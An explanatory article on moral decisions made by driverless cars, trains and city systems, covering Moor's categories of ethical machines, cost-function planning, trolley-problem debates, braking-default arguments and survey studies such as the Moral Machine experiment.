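# Moral decisions by machines in cars, public transport and city systems

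## What makes a decision by a car, a train or a city system a moral one?

Driverless cars, automated buses and trains, and the software that runs city streets all make choices that affect how safe people are, how long they wait and whom the authorities stop for questioning. Most of these choices look like ordinary engineering. For example, a driverless car may come up behind a cyclist on a two-way road while another vehicle approaches from the opposite direction. The car can pass close to the cyclist, move out towards the centre line, or stay behind until the road clears. Passing close puts the cyclist in more danger. Moving out lowers that danger but raises the chance of a collision that would hurt the people in both vehicles. Waiting is the safest option, but it delays the passengers and the drivers behind them.

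In a similar example from the Bavarian research institute bidt, a car that moves closer to a cyclist raises both the probability of a collision and the harm the cyclist can expect. *Integrating ethical principles into AI systems* (Poszler, 2024), a doctoral dissertation from the Technical University of Munich, describes a patent Google published in 2014 on where a driverless car should position itself within its lane to reduce its own exposure to risk. Moving a few centimetres to the left or right can shift risk from the people in the car to somebody outside it.

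A machine makes a moral decision when its software determines how harm, risk or burden falls on different people, whether or not its designers saw the choice as moral. A car makes such a decision when it sets how much room to leave a cyclist, but not when it chooses between two parking spaces that are equally safe and convenient for everyone. By this definition, the machine does not need consciousness or understanding. The engineers who wrote the software chose the general rule, but they knew nothing of the particular cyclist or road, and the software uses the rule to set the actual distance.

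Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines act in morally acceptable ways, but its practitioners have different aims. Poszler describes the aim as building technologies that can process moral information and make moral choices. Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018), in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, set the more modest goal of building machines that meet people's expectations of ethical behaviour, whatever philosophical theory might justify those expectations.

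### Moor's classes of ethical machine

In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the philosopher James Moor sorted machines by how ethics enters their workings. An *ethical impact agent* is any machine whose actions help or harm people, intentionally or not. Moor's examples include a digital watch that helps its owner get to appointments on time, and the robot jockeys that reduced the exploitation of children in Qatar's camel races. An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. Examples include a cockpit alarm that warns pilots they are approaching the ground and a cash machine that must pay out the right amount.

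An *explicit ethical agent* can identify and process ethical information about many kinds of situation and work out a reasonable answer when principles conflict. In Moor's phrase, it acts from ethics and not merely according to ethics. *Full ethical agents*, the highest category, also have consciousness, intentionality and free will; normal adult humans are the standard example. Moor thought full agency was too high a target for research and implicit agency too low.

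Much of today's transport technology is easy to classify. A scheduling program that gives one district fewer evening buses has an ethical impact, even if nobody considered it. A system that stops a train when it passes a red signal is an implicit ethical agent, because engineers designed it to protect life.

Driverless cars have caused more disagreement. Czyszczoń (2025), in *Artificial intelligence as a moral agent*, regards autonomous vehicles as implicit agents because their moral behaviour consists of safety constraints that designers wrote in advance. His argument is conceptual and does not rest on an inspection of any company's code. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues give a more general reason for the same answer. They hold that a machine is no more an ethical reasoner than a pocket calculator if it only receives a table of numbers for the possible outcomes and calculates which action gives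 the best result. They hold the same view even if the machine works out the numbers itself, provided that the process involves no autonomy. Many driving systems choose their path by this kind of calculation.

Poszler, by contrast, counts self-driving vehicles among "artificial moral agents", a term she equates with Moor's explicit agents. The dispute is partly about what "explicit" means. For Poszler it is enough that the algorithm makes explicit use of ethical considerations, while Dyrkolbotn and colleagues require the machine to interpret the norms for itself. The stricter definition seems more useful for transport because it makes clear who did the moral thinking. Under that definition, a research planner with a fairness term in its formula is still an implicit agent, because people decided what fairness meant and the machine only does the arithmetic.

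Dyrkolbotn and colleagues also criticise Moor's scheme because it sorts machines by their internal logic, which in complex software is often too opaque to examine. They propose judging machines by their behaviour instead. A machine would count as explicitly ethical if some theory of ethical action predicts its behaviour better than any rival theory does, and if nobody can guarantee that it will always choose the ethical action. A train whose good conduct engineers could prove in advance would therefore rank below explicitly ethical machines, although most passengers would prefer it. Such proofs are rarely possible on open roads. The paper gives the example of a vehicle that could greatly reduce the risk of a serious accident by breaking a traffic rule. The public may well expect the vehicle to break it, and the researchers doubt that a machine without some explicit ethical agency could meet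 that expectation.

### From sensors to steering

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that do the whole driving task without a human driver, at least under stated conditions. Perception software uses data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) to identify and locate objects on the road. Prediction software estimates where each object will go next. Planning software chooses what the vehicle will do, and control software turns the plan into steering, throttle and braking.

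Lim and Taeihagh (2019), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making in AVs*, divide planning into choosing a route, choosing a manoeuvre such as overtaking, and working out the detailed motion that carries out the manoeuvre. The trajectory planner handles the detailed motion by picking the vehicle's path and speed for the next few seconds. Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Driving Ethics*, point out that it chooses from a continuous range of paths, whereas the person at the switch in the trolley problem, a thought experiment about a runaway tram, has only two tracks to choose from.

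Moral decisions can be made before the car plans its movements, when someone sets how certain the perception software must be to classify a shape as a person. If this threshold is very high, the software will miss some people, and if it is very low, the car will brake hard for shadows and plastic bags. Engineers call an automatic intervention without real danger a false activation, and it puts the passengers and the driver behind at risk. Whoever sets the threshold is therefore trading the safety of people the car might hit against the safety of its passengers and the driver behind, perhaps while thinking only about sensor noise.

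Most of the ethical literature nevertheless concentrates on the planner, because many planners compare their options explicitly, using a cost function. This formula scores each option, and the software chooses the one with the lowest score. The score can include discomfort, delay, distance from the lane centre and risk. Risk, in its usual technical sense, is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do.

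Invented numbers for the cyclist case illustrate this, with harm scored from 0 to 100 points and probabilities given as collisions per million manoeuvres.

| Option | Risk to the cyclist | Risk to people in the two vehicles | Total risk | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass at 1 metre | 4 × 80 = 320 | 1 × 50 = 50 | 370 | none |
| Pass at 1.5 metres | 2 × 80 = 160 | 4 × 50 = 200 | 360 | none |
| Wait behind | 0.5 × 80 = 40 | 0 | 40 | 15 seconds |

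The two ways of passing have almost the same total, but the wider pass halves the cyclist's risk and quadruples the risk to the people in the vehicles. A formula that compares only totals does not take this difference into account. The weight given to delay matters just as much. If the designers count each second of delay as 10 points, waiting scores 190 and the car stays behind the bicycle. At 25 points a second, waiting scores 415, so the car passes at 1.5 metres and the cyclist's risk is four times what it would have been if the car had waited. An engineer could easily mistake this weight for a comfort setting.

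Some systems learn part of this behaviour instead of following a formula that engineers wrote. In reinforcement learning, software improves by trial and error, using a reward signal that marks the outcomes it should seek. The people who design the reward must still decide what a second is worth. Software that learns from recorded human driving picks up the drivers' habits, including how closely they passed bicycles.

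### Levels of automation

SAE International, an engineering standards body, divides driving automation into six levels. At Level 0 the human does all the driving, though the car may give warnings. Level 1 adds a single form of continuous assistance, such as adaptive cruise control, and Level 2 combines steering with speed control while the driver supervises throughout. At Level 3 the car drives itself in certain conditions, such as a motorway traffic jam, and the human must take over when asked. A Level 4 vehicle, such as a robotaxi (a driverless taxi), needs no human driver within a defined area or set of conditions. A Level 5 car would drive itself anywhere and in all conditions, but no company had produced one commercially when Poszler wrote.

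Railways have their own scale of automation, from grade 0 to grade 4. At grade 0, a driver runs the train by sight. Grade 1 adds automatic protection, which brakes the train if it goes too fast or passes a stop signal. At grade 2, the train starts, runs and stops automatically, while a driver in the cab watches the track and usually works the doors. At grade 3, there is no driver in the cab, but an attendant stays on board. At grade 4, the train needs no staff on board.

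Both scales measure how much of the work the machine does, which is a poor guide to how hard its moral decisions are. An automatic emergency brake in an ordinary car driven by a human can determine who gets hurt, while a grade 4 metro with platform doors may run for months without encountering anyone on the track. The level does affect how often a human can intervene before the software's choice takes effect.

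### What each setting has to share out

A car's decisions mainly distribute physical risk among people with very unequal protection. Passengers are protected by the car's steel body and airbags, while pedestrians and cyclists, whom traffic researchers call vulnerable road users, have no such protection.

Many passengers on buses and trains stand or sit without a seat belt. Hard braking may save a pedestrian but throw an elderly passenger to the floor, so the software has to weigh the safety of people inside against that of people outside, even when no collision follows. A train also cannot steer and needs a long distance to stop. Much of the decision therefore lies in earlier choices about speed, doors and what counts as an obstacle.

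City systems affect who has to wait and who comes under suspicion, though they seldom hit anyone. A longer green phase for cars makes people on foot wait longer. Street cameras, and software that flags passengers for ticket checks, can cast suspicion on innocent people, and a false match can take up an hour of someone's time or do much more harm. City systems also overlap with cars. Lim and Taeihagh describe driverless cars as a central part of the "smart city", in which vehicles and road infrastructure exchange data. They warn that software trained on such data could come to penalise pedestrians for their age, gender or health, exposing some groups to more risk than others without anyone having intended it.

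### Why researchers use transport as a testbed

Machine ethics began with rather abstract questions, and Poszler argues that studying one concrete technology is a better way to find out whether the field's proposals are feasible. Transport offers many cases. A planner that updates its path ten times a second makes 36,000 choices an hour. Most are trivial, but the small differences in risk add up across a fleet. According to bidt, a human driver's decision affects only the immediate surroundings, while similarly programmed vehicles repeat the same decision wherever they go.

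Human drivers act largely on instinct, particularly in an emergency, and often can't explain their actions well afterwards. An automated vehicle can store what its sensors detected and which path the planner chose, so engineers can replay the scene with a different weight in the formula. However, the companies hold most of these records, and a record of the path doesn't explain why the planner chose it. *According to Whose Morals?* (2025), an article on driving software and the law, adds that when a deep-learning system causes an accident, it is hard to establish why it acted as it did.

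Researchers can also compare a vehicle's behaviour with public rules. Developers program vehicles to obey traffic law, which already settles many questions of priority. Researchers would lack such a standard for, say, a household robot. Moor thought that machines' shortage of common-sense knowledge was probably the most serious objection to robot ethics, and that machines would do best in limited settings. A metro line is such a setting, more so than a city street. But rules have limits. Moor observed that a robot bound by Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law, which forbids it to let any human come to harm, might interfere with many ordinary plans because they involve some risk. Similarly, a bus could not operate if it were forbidden to impose any risk on anyone.

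Finally, these decisions affect people who did not agree to take part. A robotaxi passenger has at least ordered the ride, but the cyclist in the next lane has not agreed to anything, and neither has the pedestrian whose face a street camera compares with a watch list. Moor distinguished whether a machine is competent to decide from whether people should let it. His example was a robot that could choose a person's next meal perfectly well, although she would rather choose for herself. She can refuse the robot's help, whereas the cyclist can avoid the robotaxi's decisions only by staying off the road.

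## Does a driverless car need an answer to the trolley problem?

The trolley problem goes back to a 1967 paper on abortion by the British philosopher Philippa Foot. She imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one narrow track to another. Five men are working on the track ahead and one man on the other, and the tram will kill anyone on the track it enters. Most people think the driver may steer towards the one. Foot compared him with a judge who could stop a murderous riot by having an innocent person executed. Most people think the judge must not do this, although he too would be exchanging one life for several. Foot explained the difference by arguing that the duty not to harm people is stricter than the duty to help them. The driver will kill somebody whatever he does, so he may choose to kill fewer people, but the judge would have to kill someone to help the others.

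Judith Jarvis Thomson, an American philosopher, then replaced the driver with a bystander who can throw a switch. The bystander would kill one person by acting but only let five die by doing nothing, so throwing the switch seems wrong under Foot's explanation. Thomson still thought it permissible. Yet it seems wrong to push a large man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, even though this also kills one person and saves five. *Enter Technico* (Hölzer, 2025), a review article on the ethics of driverless cars, cites a study in which about 90% of people accepted throwing the switch and about 10% accepted the push.

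Lawlor (2021), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, points out that Thomson gave the name "trolley problem" to the puzzle of explaining such differences. Writers on driverless cars often use the term more simply, for any crash in which the car must hit one person or another. Some of the disagreement about whether cars need an answer comes from this change of meaning.

### From trams to cars

Newspapers took up the comparison between driverless cars and the trolley problem around 2015, but philosophers had thought of similar cases earlier. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, points to a 1996 book in which the philosopher Frances Kamm imagined a self-driving ambulance whose makers had to decide in advance whether it should ever run over pedestrians to get dying patients to hospital in time. In 2009 Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen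 suggested that driverless trains might be among the first machines to face trolley cases. The philosopher Patrick Lin wrote in 2015 that the thought experiment might now occur on real roads.

*Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* (Davnall, 2019) discusses Lin's best-known case, in which a car can swerve left and kill an eight-year-old girl, swerve right and kill an eighty-year-old grandmother, or carry straight on and kill both. The transport researcher Noah Goodall proposed a less contrived case, in which a car is crossing a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus swerves into its lane. The car can either brake and hit the bus or swerve and hit the side of the bridge. Millions of people later judged broadly similar cases in an online survey, the Moral Machine.

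The argument that cars need an answer starts from the fact that no car can be perfectly safe. Nyholm (2018), in *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*, concludes that engineers must therefore program cars for crashes as well as for ordinary driving. A human driver in an emergency has a second or less to react, and the law makes some allowance for that. Programmers have plenty of time, and their choice applies to every car of the same design. They can't avoid the choice by leaving crashes out of the program. Hübner and White (2018), in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, observe that the car will still react, and that its ordinary control software will determine how.

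This argument shows that every driverless car has some built-in way of crashing, but it doesn't show that the car must compare its possible victims. Engineers can also set a rule in advance such as "brake as hard as possible and stay in the lane", which requires no guess about anybody's age. In Robohub's *Slow down that runaway ethical trolley* (2015), the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith similarly suggested giving weights to a few general rules, such as slowing down, avoiding people and staying in the lane, and accepting that they will sometimes fail. He thought the dilemmas "overhyped" compared with the question of how safe automated cars must be before companies may sell them.

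### Uncertainty and responsibility

In 2016, Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids made an influential case against comparing driverless-car crashes to the trolley problem. In their main example, a heavy truck veers towards a car carrying five people, and the car can save them only by swerving into an elderly pedestrian. Readers of a trolley story know who will die, but a real car can only estimate the outcome, because small differences in speed or angle change the injuries and a pedestrian may jump clear or freeze. Nyholm and Smids hold that reasoning about risks differs in kind from reasoning about known outcomes. They add that trolley stories leave out moral and legal responsibility, which matters a great deal after a real crash.

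Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, replies with the standard theory of decisions under risk. Suppose a car doesn't know whether a pedestrian will step into the road. For each action, the theory extends the usual calculation of risk to every possible outcome, good or bad, and adds up the results:

expected value of an action = Σ (probability of each outcome × value of that outcome)

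Sensors and prediction software can supply the probability of each outcome, but somebody has to decide how bad each outcome is, and whether killing a person is worse than failing to save one. Keeling thinks trolley cases help with those decisions. He compares them to the ideal gas law, which describes a gas whose particles take up no space. No such gas exists, but the law predicts the behaviour of many real gases quite well.

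In one of Keeling's cases, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. If a driverless car brakes, he will hit the crowd and kill people. If it accelerates into him, it will kill him and save them. If reducing harm were all that mattered, the car would have to accelerate. Keeling assumes that braking is permissible, and concludes that the difference between doing harm and allowing it also matters.

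The reply refutes the claim that trolley cases are irrelevant, but it doesn't fully answer Nyholm and Smids. The formula treats a 1% chance of a death as one hundredth as bad as a certain death, and anyone who thinks risk raises separate moral questions can reject that step. Nyholm's later position is milder than the 2016 paper might suggest. He now thinks the comparison is always somewhat useful, because even listing the differences helps show what matters in real crashes.

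### The approach to a crossing

In *Why mundane situations are more complex for self-driving cars*, Johannes Himmelreich, a philosopher who worked with engineers at Stanford's automotive research centre, recalls expecting to discuss whether a car should save its passengers or pedestrians. The lab meetings dealt instead with how a car should approach a pedestrian crossing. A car moving faster than walking pace can't avoid a child who runs out at the last second, but nobody would accept a transport system that moved at walking pace, so someone has to choose a speed. Himmelreich writes that "algorithms become policy", because in a future with only driverless cars that choice would govern all traffic.

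Copying human drivers would not solve the problem, because they are often unfair. Himmelreich cites research in Portland which found that twice as many cars passed black pedestrians waiting to cross as passed white pedestrians, and that the black pedestrians waited a third longer.

He also doubts that a car could ever face a real trolley choice. If it is going slowly enough to choose, it can probably stop, and if it is going too fast to stop, it probably lacks the control to carry out its choice. Answers to trolley cases are also usually explicit rules, whereas much driving software relies on neural networks, which learn from examples. And because people disagree about morality, Himmelreich thinks society needs a political compromise more than a correct answer. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles*, which takes up his argument, adds that philosophers can ignore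 what a court would do to someone who pushed a stranger in front of a trolley, but nobody should ignore the law when putting cars on the streets of San Francisco or Guangzhou.

Keeling accepts part of this. He thinks the objection about software defeats "collision optimisation algorithms", which take a trolley case as input and return the permitted actions. The philosopher Derek Leben designed one that compares everyone's chances of survival and picks the action that gives the worst-placed person the best chance. A real car often can't determine how many people are involved, let alone how likely each is to survive. But Keeling distinguishes a method of deciding from an account of what makes a decision right. A utilitarian may believe that the best action is the one that produces the most happiness and still advise people not to calculate happiness for every decision. In the same way, a principle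 drawn from trolley cases can guide a design team even if the car's software doesn't apply it. As for politics, Keeling agrees that the public must be able to accept the rules, but points out that a majority could agree on something immoral.

This makes the trolley problem a question for the design team rather than the car, so it no longer conflicts with Himmelreich's main concern. The team may well conclude that killing is worse than letting die and still not know how fast the car should approach a crossing.

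### People outside the car's path

Lawlor uses Thomson's method to argue that a car should not swerve in a dilemma case if that would put others at risk, even if it is right to turn the trolley. In one of his cases, set in Britain, where cars drive on the left, seven adults are waiting to cross. One runs and safely reaches the empty far lane. Five follow too late and are still in front of the car, and the seventh stays on the pavement. The car can't stop in time. It can brake and hit the five, swerve right and hit the first runner, or swerve left and hit the person on the pavement.

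Most people find swerving left much worse than swerving right, though it would be no worse if only the number of victims mattered. Lawlor explains this by calling the pavement a "safe space", where people are entitled to expect that no car will come. He extends this entitlement to anyone who is where they are allowed to be, including the first runner, a cyclist in a cycle lane and the car's passengers. If cars swerved to save the larger group, a careful person could be killed because five others were careless.

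Lawlor prefers this rule to one based on blame, partly because a car can't judge blame. Its sensors can't distinguish a person who stepped into the road from one the wind blew there. People on the same vehicle may also not be equally to blame. If a motorcyclist with a passenger jumps a red light, the motorcyclist is at fault and the passenger isn't, but the car can't hit one without the other. The rule only limits what a car may do to people, so it doesn't require a car to block a stray vehicle to protect a crowd.

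Lawlor also says that trolley cases can include probabilities, and he adds some to the truck case. If the car stays in its lane, the chance of a collision is 90%, and each of the five passengers then has a 40% chance of dying. If it swerves, it has a 10% chance of hitting the pedestrian, who then has a 10% chance of dying. Staying in the lane therefore means 1.8 expected deaths (5 × 0.9 × 0.4), and swerving means 0.01. Lawlor still says the car should not swerve. He argues that a 1% risk of death is far from negligible, and that a surgeon may not impose that risk on an unwilling patient to save five others.

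This is a lot to sacrifice for a rule, and many readers will think it too much. Lawlor suggests that predictable cars might make people more careful and so save lives overall, but he offers no data and relies mainly on the moral argument. He also does not say how small a risk must be to count as negligible.

### What the tyres allow

Rebecca Davnall, a philosopher at the University of Liverpool, uses physics to reach a similar rule. A car brakes and turns through its tyres, which can exert only so much force before they slide. Davnall points out that braking and steering share this limited force. A sliding tyre usually grips less than a rolling one, so a car that exceeds the limit loses both braking power and control.

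The cost is easy to calculate for a car travelling at 14 metres per second, about 50 km/h, on a road where its tyres can slow it by at most 8 m/s². Leaving aside the time the car needs to react, its stopping distance is the square of its speed divided by twice its deceleration:

14² ÷ (2 × 8) = 12.3 metres

Now suppose that steering takes 60% of the grip. Braking and steering forces act at right angles, so they combine by Pythagoras's theorem, and 80% is left for braking (0.6² + 0.8² = 1). The deceleration falls to 6.4 m/s²:

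14² ÷ (2 × 6.4) = 15.3 metres

After 12.3 metres, when the first car has stopped, the second is still moving at about 6 m/s, or 23 km/h.

A small difference in speed can greatly change a pedestrian's risk of death. Davnall cites research which found that the risk at 50 km/h was more than twice the risk at 40 km/h and more than five times the risk at 30 km/h. A car that swerves may spin and hit something side-on. Figures she cites put the driver's risk of death in a 30 mph impact at 3% in a frontal collision and 25% when another vehicle hits the side of the car.

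A car may still do better to steer, even though steering reduces its braking. At 30 m/s, a motorway speed, the same car needs about 56 metres to stop. If it used all its grip to steer, it could move two metres sideways in roughly 21 metres, ignoring the time it takes to turn the wheels and straighten up. A fast car with an empty lane beside it might therefore steer around something that it would hit if it only braked. Davnall's argument applies to crowded places where every path ends in a collision. There, she argues, losing control is much more dangerous than a controlled stop.

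That covers many of the philosophers' cases, provided that the car's own motion is the main source of danger and no other vehicle is involved. One example is Lin's case of the girl and the grandmother, where he stipulates that going straight kills both, so a swerve saves a life. Davnall rejects those terms for real cars, because a braking car hits people more slowly and a swerve isn't certain to miss either of them. She gives a similar answer when the groups differ in size, because cameras view a crowd from the side and can't count the people at the back, and startled pedestrians may run into the path of the swerve.

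Cases with several vehicles are harder. If a truck is coming head-on, even a car that has stopped will be hit hard. Mounting a low kerb and then braking may be safer, depending on the width of the road and who is on the pavement. In another of Davnall's cases, a loose tarpaulin blows in front of a car with a truck close behind, and a full emergency stop could do more harm than driving into the tarpaulin. She still thinks general braking is worth considering in such cases, but admits that her justification is incomplete.

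### Braking as the default

Hölzer applies these arguments to a 2025 book by Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair, *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*. Paulo and Kirchmair hold that a car may change course to spare a larger group, but that nobody may send a small occupied car into its path as a barrier. Hölzer replies that philosophers have never agreed on why the first is permissible and the second is not, and that Thomson herself later rejected the view that the bystander may turn the trolley. He also objects that Paulo and Kirchmair set probabilities aside when they defend trolley cases, but then tell regulators that probabilities matter.

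Hölzer proposes that braking should be the default in a crash. He finds support in UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that keep their lane without the driver's help. It allows an evasive manoeuvre only if the manoeuvre is at least as safe as braking for both the occupants and other road users, does not cause a collision with anyone in the car's predicted path, and does not force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably. His default is less strict than Davnall's rule, since it would last only until software can estimate well enough how dangerous swerving would be.

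Hölzer works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, though he wrote the review as a doctoral student in Hamburg and says the views are his own. His employer has an interest in the question because, as Davnall notes, a braking rule is also easy for a manufacturer to defend in court, but this does not make the rule wrong. Hölzer also thinks a 2025 paper by Kirchmair, Leon Sütfeld and J. Bronson fills some of the book's gaps. They discuss how a car chooses its path and call for a precise definition of ethically acceptable behaviour that regulators could test software against.

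Programming a car to brake by default is a moral decision, because the harm then falls on whoever is already in its path, and the people in the car behind face some risk. Braking is still the best-supported rule for a crash with no safe way out and no other vehicle involved, and a car can follow it without ranking anybody's life. The open question is how much risk a car may impose on someone outside its path to save others. Lawlor would forbid imposing a 1% chance of death on that person even to save five passengers, while Nyholm and Smids think many people would accept it.

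A braking rule also doesn't determine how fast the car should be going when the emergency starts. If the car approaches Himmelreich's crossing at 10 m/s instead of 14 m/s, its braking distance falls from 12.3 metres to 6.3 metres, and the last hundred metres take its passengers about three seconds longer.

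## Can public opinion settle how the car should choose?

Philosophers disagree about how much risk a car may move from one person to another, so some researchers have asked the public instead. They do so partly because people who object to a car's rules can refuse to buy it or press their government to ban it, which could keep safer cars off the road. Most of these surveys use dilemma cases, in which every option harms someone. The answers depend heavily on who takes part and which options the researchers offer.

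### Cars for other people

For *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff ran six surveys on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They asked about "utilitarian" cars, which would sacrifice their own passengers to save a larger number of people. In one survey, 76% of participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Participants approved of utilitarian cars and wanted other people to buy them, but preferred to ride in cars that protected passengers at all costs. They were especially reluctant to buy a utilitarian car when they imagined family members riding in it. They also disapproved of a law that would make such cars compulsory.

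This is a social dilemma, where each person does better by acting selfishly, although everyone would be better off if nobody did. As an invented example, suppose that a city of one million people has ten crashes a year in which a car must kill either its only passenger or five pedestrians, and that everyone rides and walks equally often. The table gives one resident's yearly risk of dying in such a crash, in chances per million.

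| The resident's own car | All other cars save the most people | All other cars protect their passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Saves the most people | 10 | 60 |
| Protects its passenger | 0 | 50 |

The resident is safer in a car that protects its passenger, whatever the other cars do. But if everyone chooses that car, each person's risk is 50 in a million, when it could be 10. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Moral Science Behind Self-Driving Cars* quotes the researchers on this "temptation to free-ride".

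Governments often pass laws to deal with free-riding, but Bonnefon and colleagues warn that a law could backfire here. Participants said they would be less willing to buy a driverless car if the law required it to be utilitarian. If driverless cars are safer than human drivers, and the law leads enough people to keep driving themselves, the delay in adopting driverless cars could cause more deaths than the law prevents.

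The purchases in these surveys were hypothetical, and probably few participants had ridden in a driverless car. Many people now use driverless cars as robotaxi passengers, who do not buy the car or choose its settings but can decline the ride. The surveys are better evidence of a conflict between people's moral views and their self-interest than of how many cars a company would sell.

### Forty million decisions

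The same three researchers later joined a larger team that built the Moral Machine, an online game about driverless cars that opened in June 2016. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions by players in 233 countries and territories. In each dilemma, a driverless car's brakes had failed, and it could stay on course or swerve. Either option would kill one group of characters and spare another. Players clicked on the outcome they found more acceptable.

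The software drew each group from 20 characters, which included babies, doctors, executives, homeless people, criminals, dogs and cats. A session had 13 dilemmas. Twelve of them tested species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status, with two dilemmas for each feature. An age dilemma might set two girls against two elderly women. The remaining dilemma combined characters completely at random.

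The software also varied three other features in every dilemma: which group would die if the car stayed on course, whether the dilemma involved passengers or only pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Awad and colleagues calculated that the six main features allowed 1,421,927 combinations of characters. The other three multiplied this by 18 (2 × 3 × 3), to about 26 million possible dilemmas, not counting the random ones.

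Because the software set the features at random, the researchers could estimate how much each one mattered on its own. They used a measure called the average marginal component effect:

effect of a feature = chance that players spare a group with the feature − chance that they spare a group with the opposite feature

They averaged this difference over all the other features. For age, the result was 0.49. One group in an age dilemma was always younger and the player had to spare exactly one group, so players spared the younger group about 75% of the time and the older group about 25%. The preference for staying on course over swerving was only 0.06, or roughly 53% against 47%.

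Players most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. They also favoured people who crossed legally, people of higher status, fit people and women, and slightly favoured pedestrians over passengers. Among the individual characters, they were most likely to spare the baby, the little girl, the little boy and the pregnant woman, and they spared criminals less often than dogs.

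Nearly half a million players filled in a survey about themselves. Age, gender, education, income, politics and religion affected the strength of some preferences, but none of them reversed a preference. Differences between countries were larger. The researchers took the 130 countries with at least 100 players and grouped those with similar answers, which produced three clusters:

- a Western cluster, with North America and much of Europe
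- an Eastern cluster, with countries such as Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia
- a Southern cluster, with Latin America, France and some territories that France once governed

Players in the Eastern cluster had a much weaker preference for sparing the young than players elsewhere, while players in the Southern cluster had a stronger one. Southern players also had a stronger preference for sparing women and fit people, and a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets.

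Some of these differences correlated with social conditions. Players in countries with greater economic inequality treated rich and poor characters more unequally, and players in countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of people who crossed illegally. A manufacturer that programmed each country's preferences into its cars would therefore have to give homeless pedestrians less protection in the more unequal countries.

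### Who played and what the game left out

The players chose to take part, and they were not typical of the public. About 70% were men, and most were in their twenties or thirties and had been to college. Awad and colleagues argue that such people are the most likely to adopt driverless cars early. They also reweighted the answers of American players to match census figures for age, gender, income and education, and found little change except in the preference for pedestrians over passengers.

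This is reassuring, but reweighting works only if an older woman who found the game online thinks like one who never heard of it. The check also covered only one country. The shortage of older players matters because the preference for sparing the young would put older people at a disadvantage.

Another problem is that Moral Machine players knew for certain who every character was and that one group would die, as in the trolley stories that Nyholm and Smids criticised. A real car's software might estimate a 60% chance that the shape ahead is a child, and a 20% chance that swerving would kill an adult on the other side. The Moral Machine results don't show what people would want the car to do then, because players never had to compare a likely harm with a less likely one.

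An engineer also cannot use the 0.49 for age as a weight in a car's cost function, because it measures how often players chose the young, not how much more they valued a young life. In a choice between two children and two pensioners, a player who would sacrifice ten pensioners for one child and a player who uses age only to break a tie would both save the children.

The format also affected the size of the preferences. In the gender dilemmas, men always faced women. The researchers expected that adding an equal number of dilemmas with similar groups on both sides would halve the measured effects of gender, age, fitness, status and species. The brakes had always failed, so players could not choose to brake, which is the default that several philosophers recommend. Players also had no way to say that the car should ignore gender.

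### Asking for equal treatment

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested how people answer when they can choose equal treatment. They surveyed 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, in samples roughly representative of each country. About half had to say which group a car should kill to save the other. The rest could also say that the car should treat both groups equally. When the groups were men and women, 87.7% of the participants who had to pick one saved the women, while 97.9% of those who could choose equal treatment did so.

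In another of their surveys, 993 Americans compared two cars. One based its decisions only on the situation, such as how many people were in danger, and the other also used personal features such as age, gender and status. Nearly 90% would rather allow the first car on the road.

In their reply to Bigman and Gray, the Moral Machine researchers objected that the first two answers said the car should "kill" one group, while the answer about equal treatment left the word out. They pointed out that equal treatment could also be described as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately, which sounds much less attractive. Bigman and Gray had already tried a more neutral wording on 843 Americans, asking whether the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. With this wording, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the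 questions, though 92.6% still wanted the car to ignore gender.

The reply also included unpublished data from 585,531 Moral Machine players. After the game, these players could set a slider for each feature, and the midpoint meant that the feature should make no difference. Each slider started at the website's estimate of the player's preference, which may have influenced where the player left it. The table compares the three methods.

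| Feature | Choices in the game | Players' sliders | Bigman and Gray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | save more | save more | save more |
| Age | save the young | save the young | treat equally |
| Crossing legally | save the law-abiding | save the law-abiding | depends on the wording |
| Social status | save higher status | treat equally | treat equally |
| Fitness | save the fit, weakly | treat equally | treat equally |
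| Gender | save women, weakly | treat equally | treat equally |

When researchers ask directly, most people want the car to ignore status, fitness and gender, and most want it to save the larger group. Only age and illegal crossing remain in dispute. On illegal crossing, 53.1% of those who saw the more neutral wording preferred to spare people who obeyed the law, a majority slim enough that a small change in the question could reverse it.

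Another objection applies however a survey is worded. In *Programming Away Human Rights and Responsibilities?* (2020), Mrinalini Kochupillai, Christoph Lütge and Franziska Poszler accept that the Moral Machine data are useful to philosophers, but argue that programming cars to follow the data would violate human rights law and human dignity. If a car kills an old man because most people would rather save someone younger, it gives his life less protection because of something he cannot change, which is unfair to him however large the majority.

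Germany had already taken this view in 2017, when a government ethics commission published rules for automated driving. Awad and colleagues explain that the rules put human life above animal life, as the players did, and leave open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many. But the rules prohibit any distinction based on personal features such as age.

The Moral Machine researchers do not claim that the players should overrule the commission. They write that policymakers should not treat the data as the final word, and they add in the supplement to Awad and colleagues that they do not suggest cars should discriminate by any of the game's categories. They say the data help governments predict the public's reaction. For example, a government that gives children no special protection will have to explain why, and should expect a backlash when a car first sacrifices a child.

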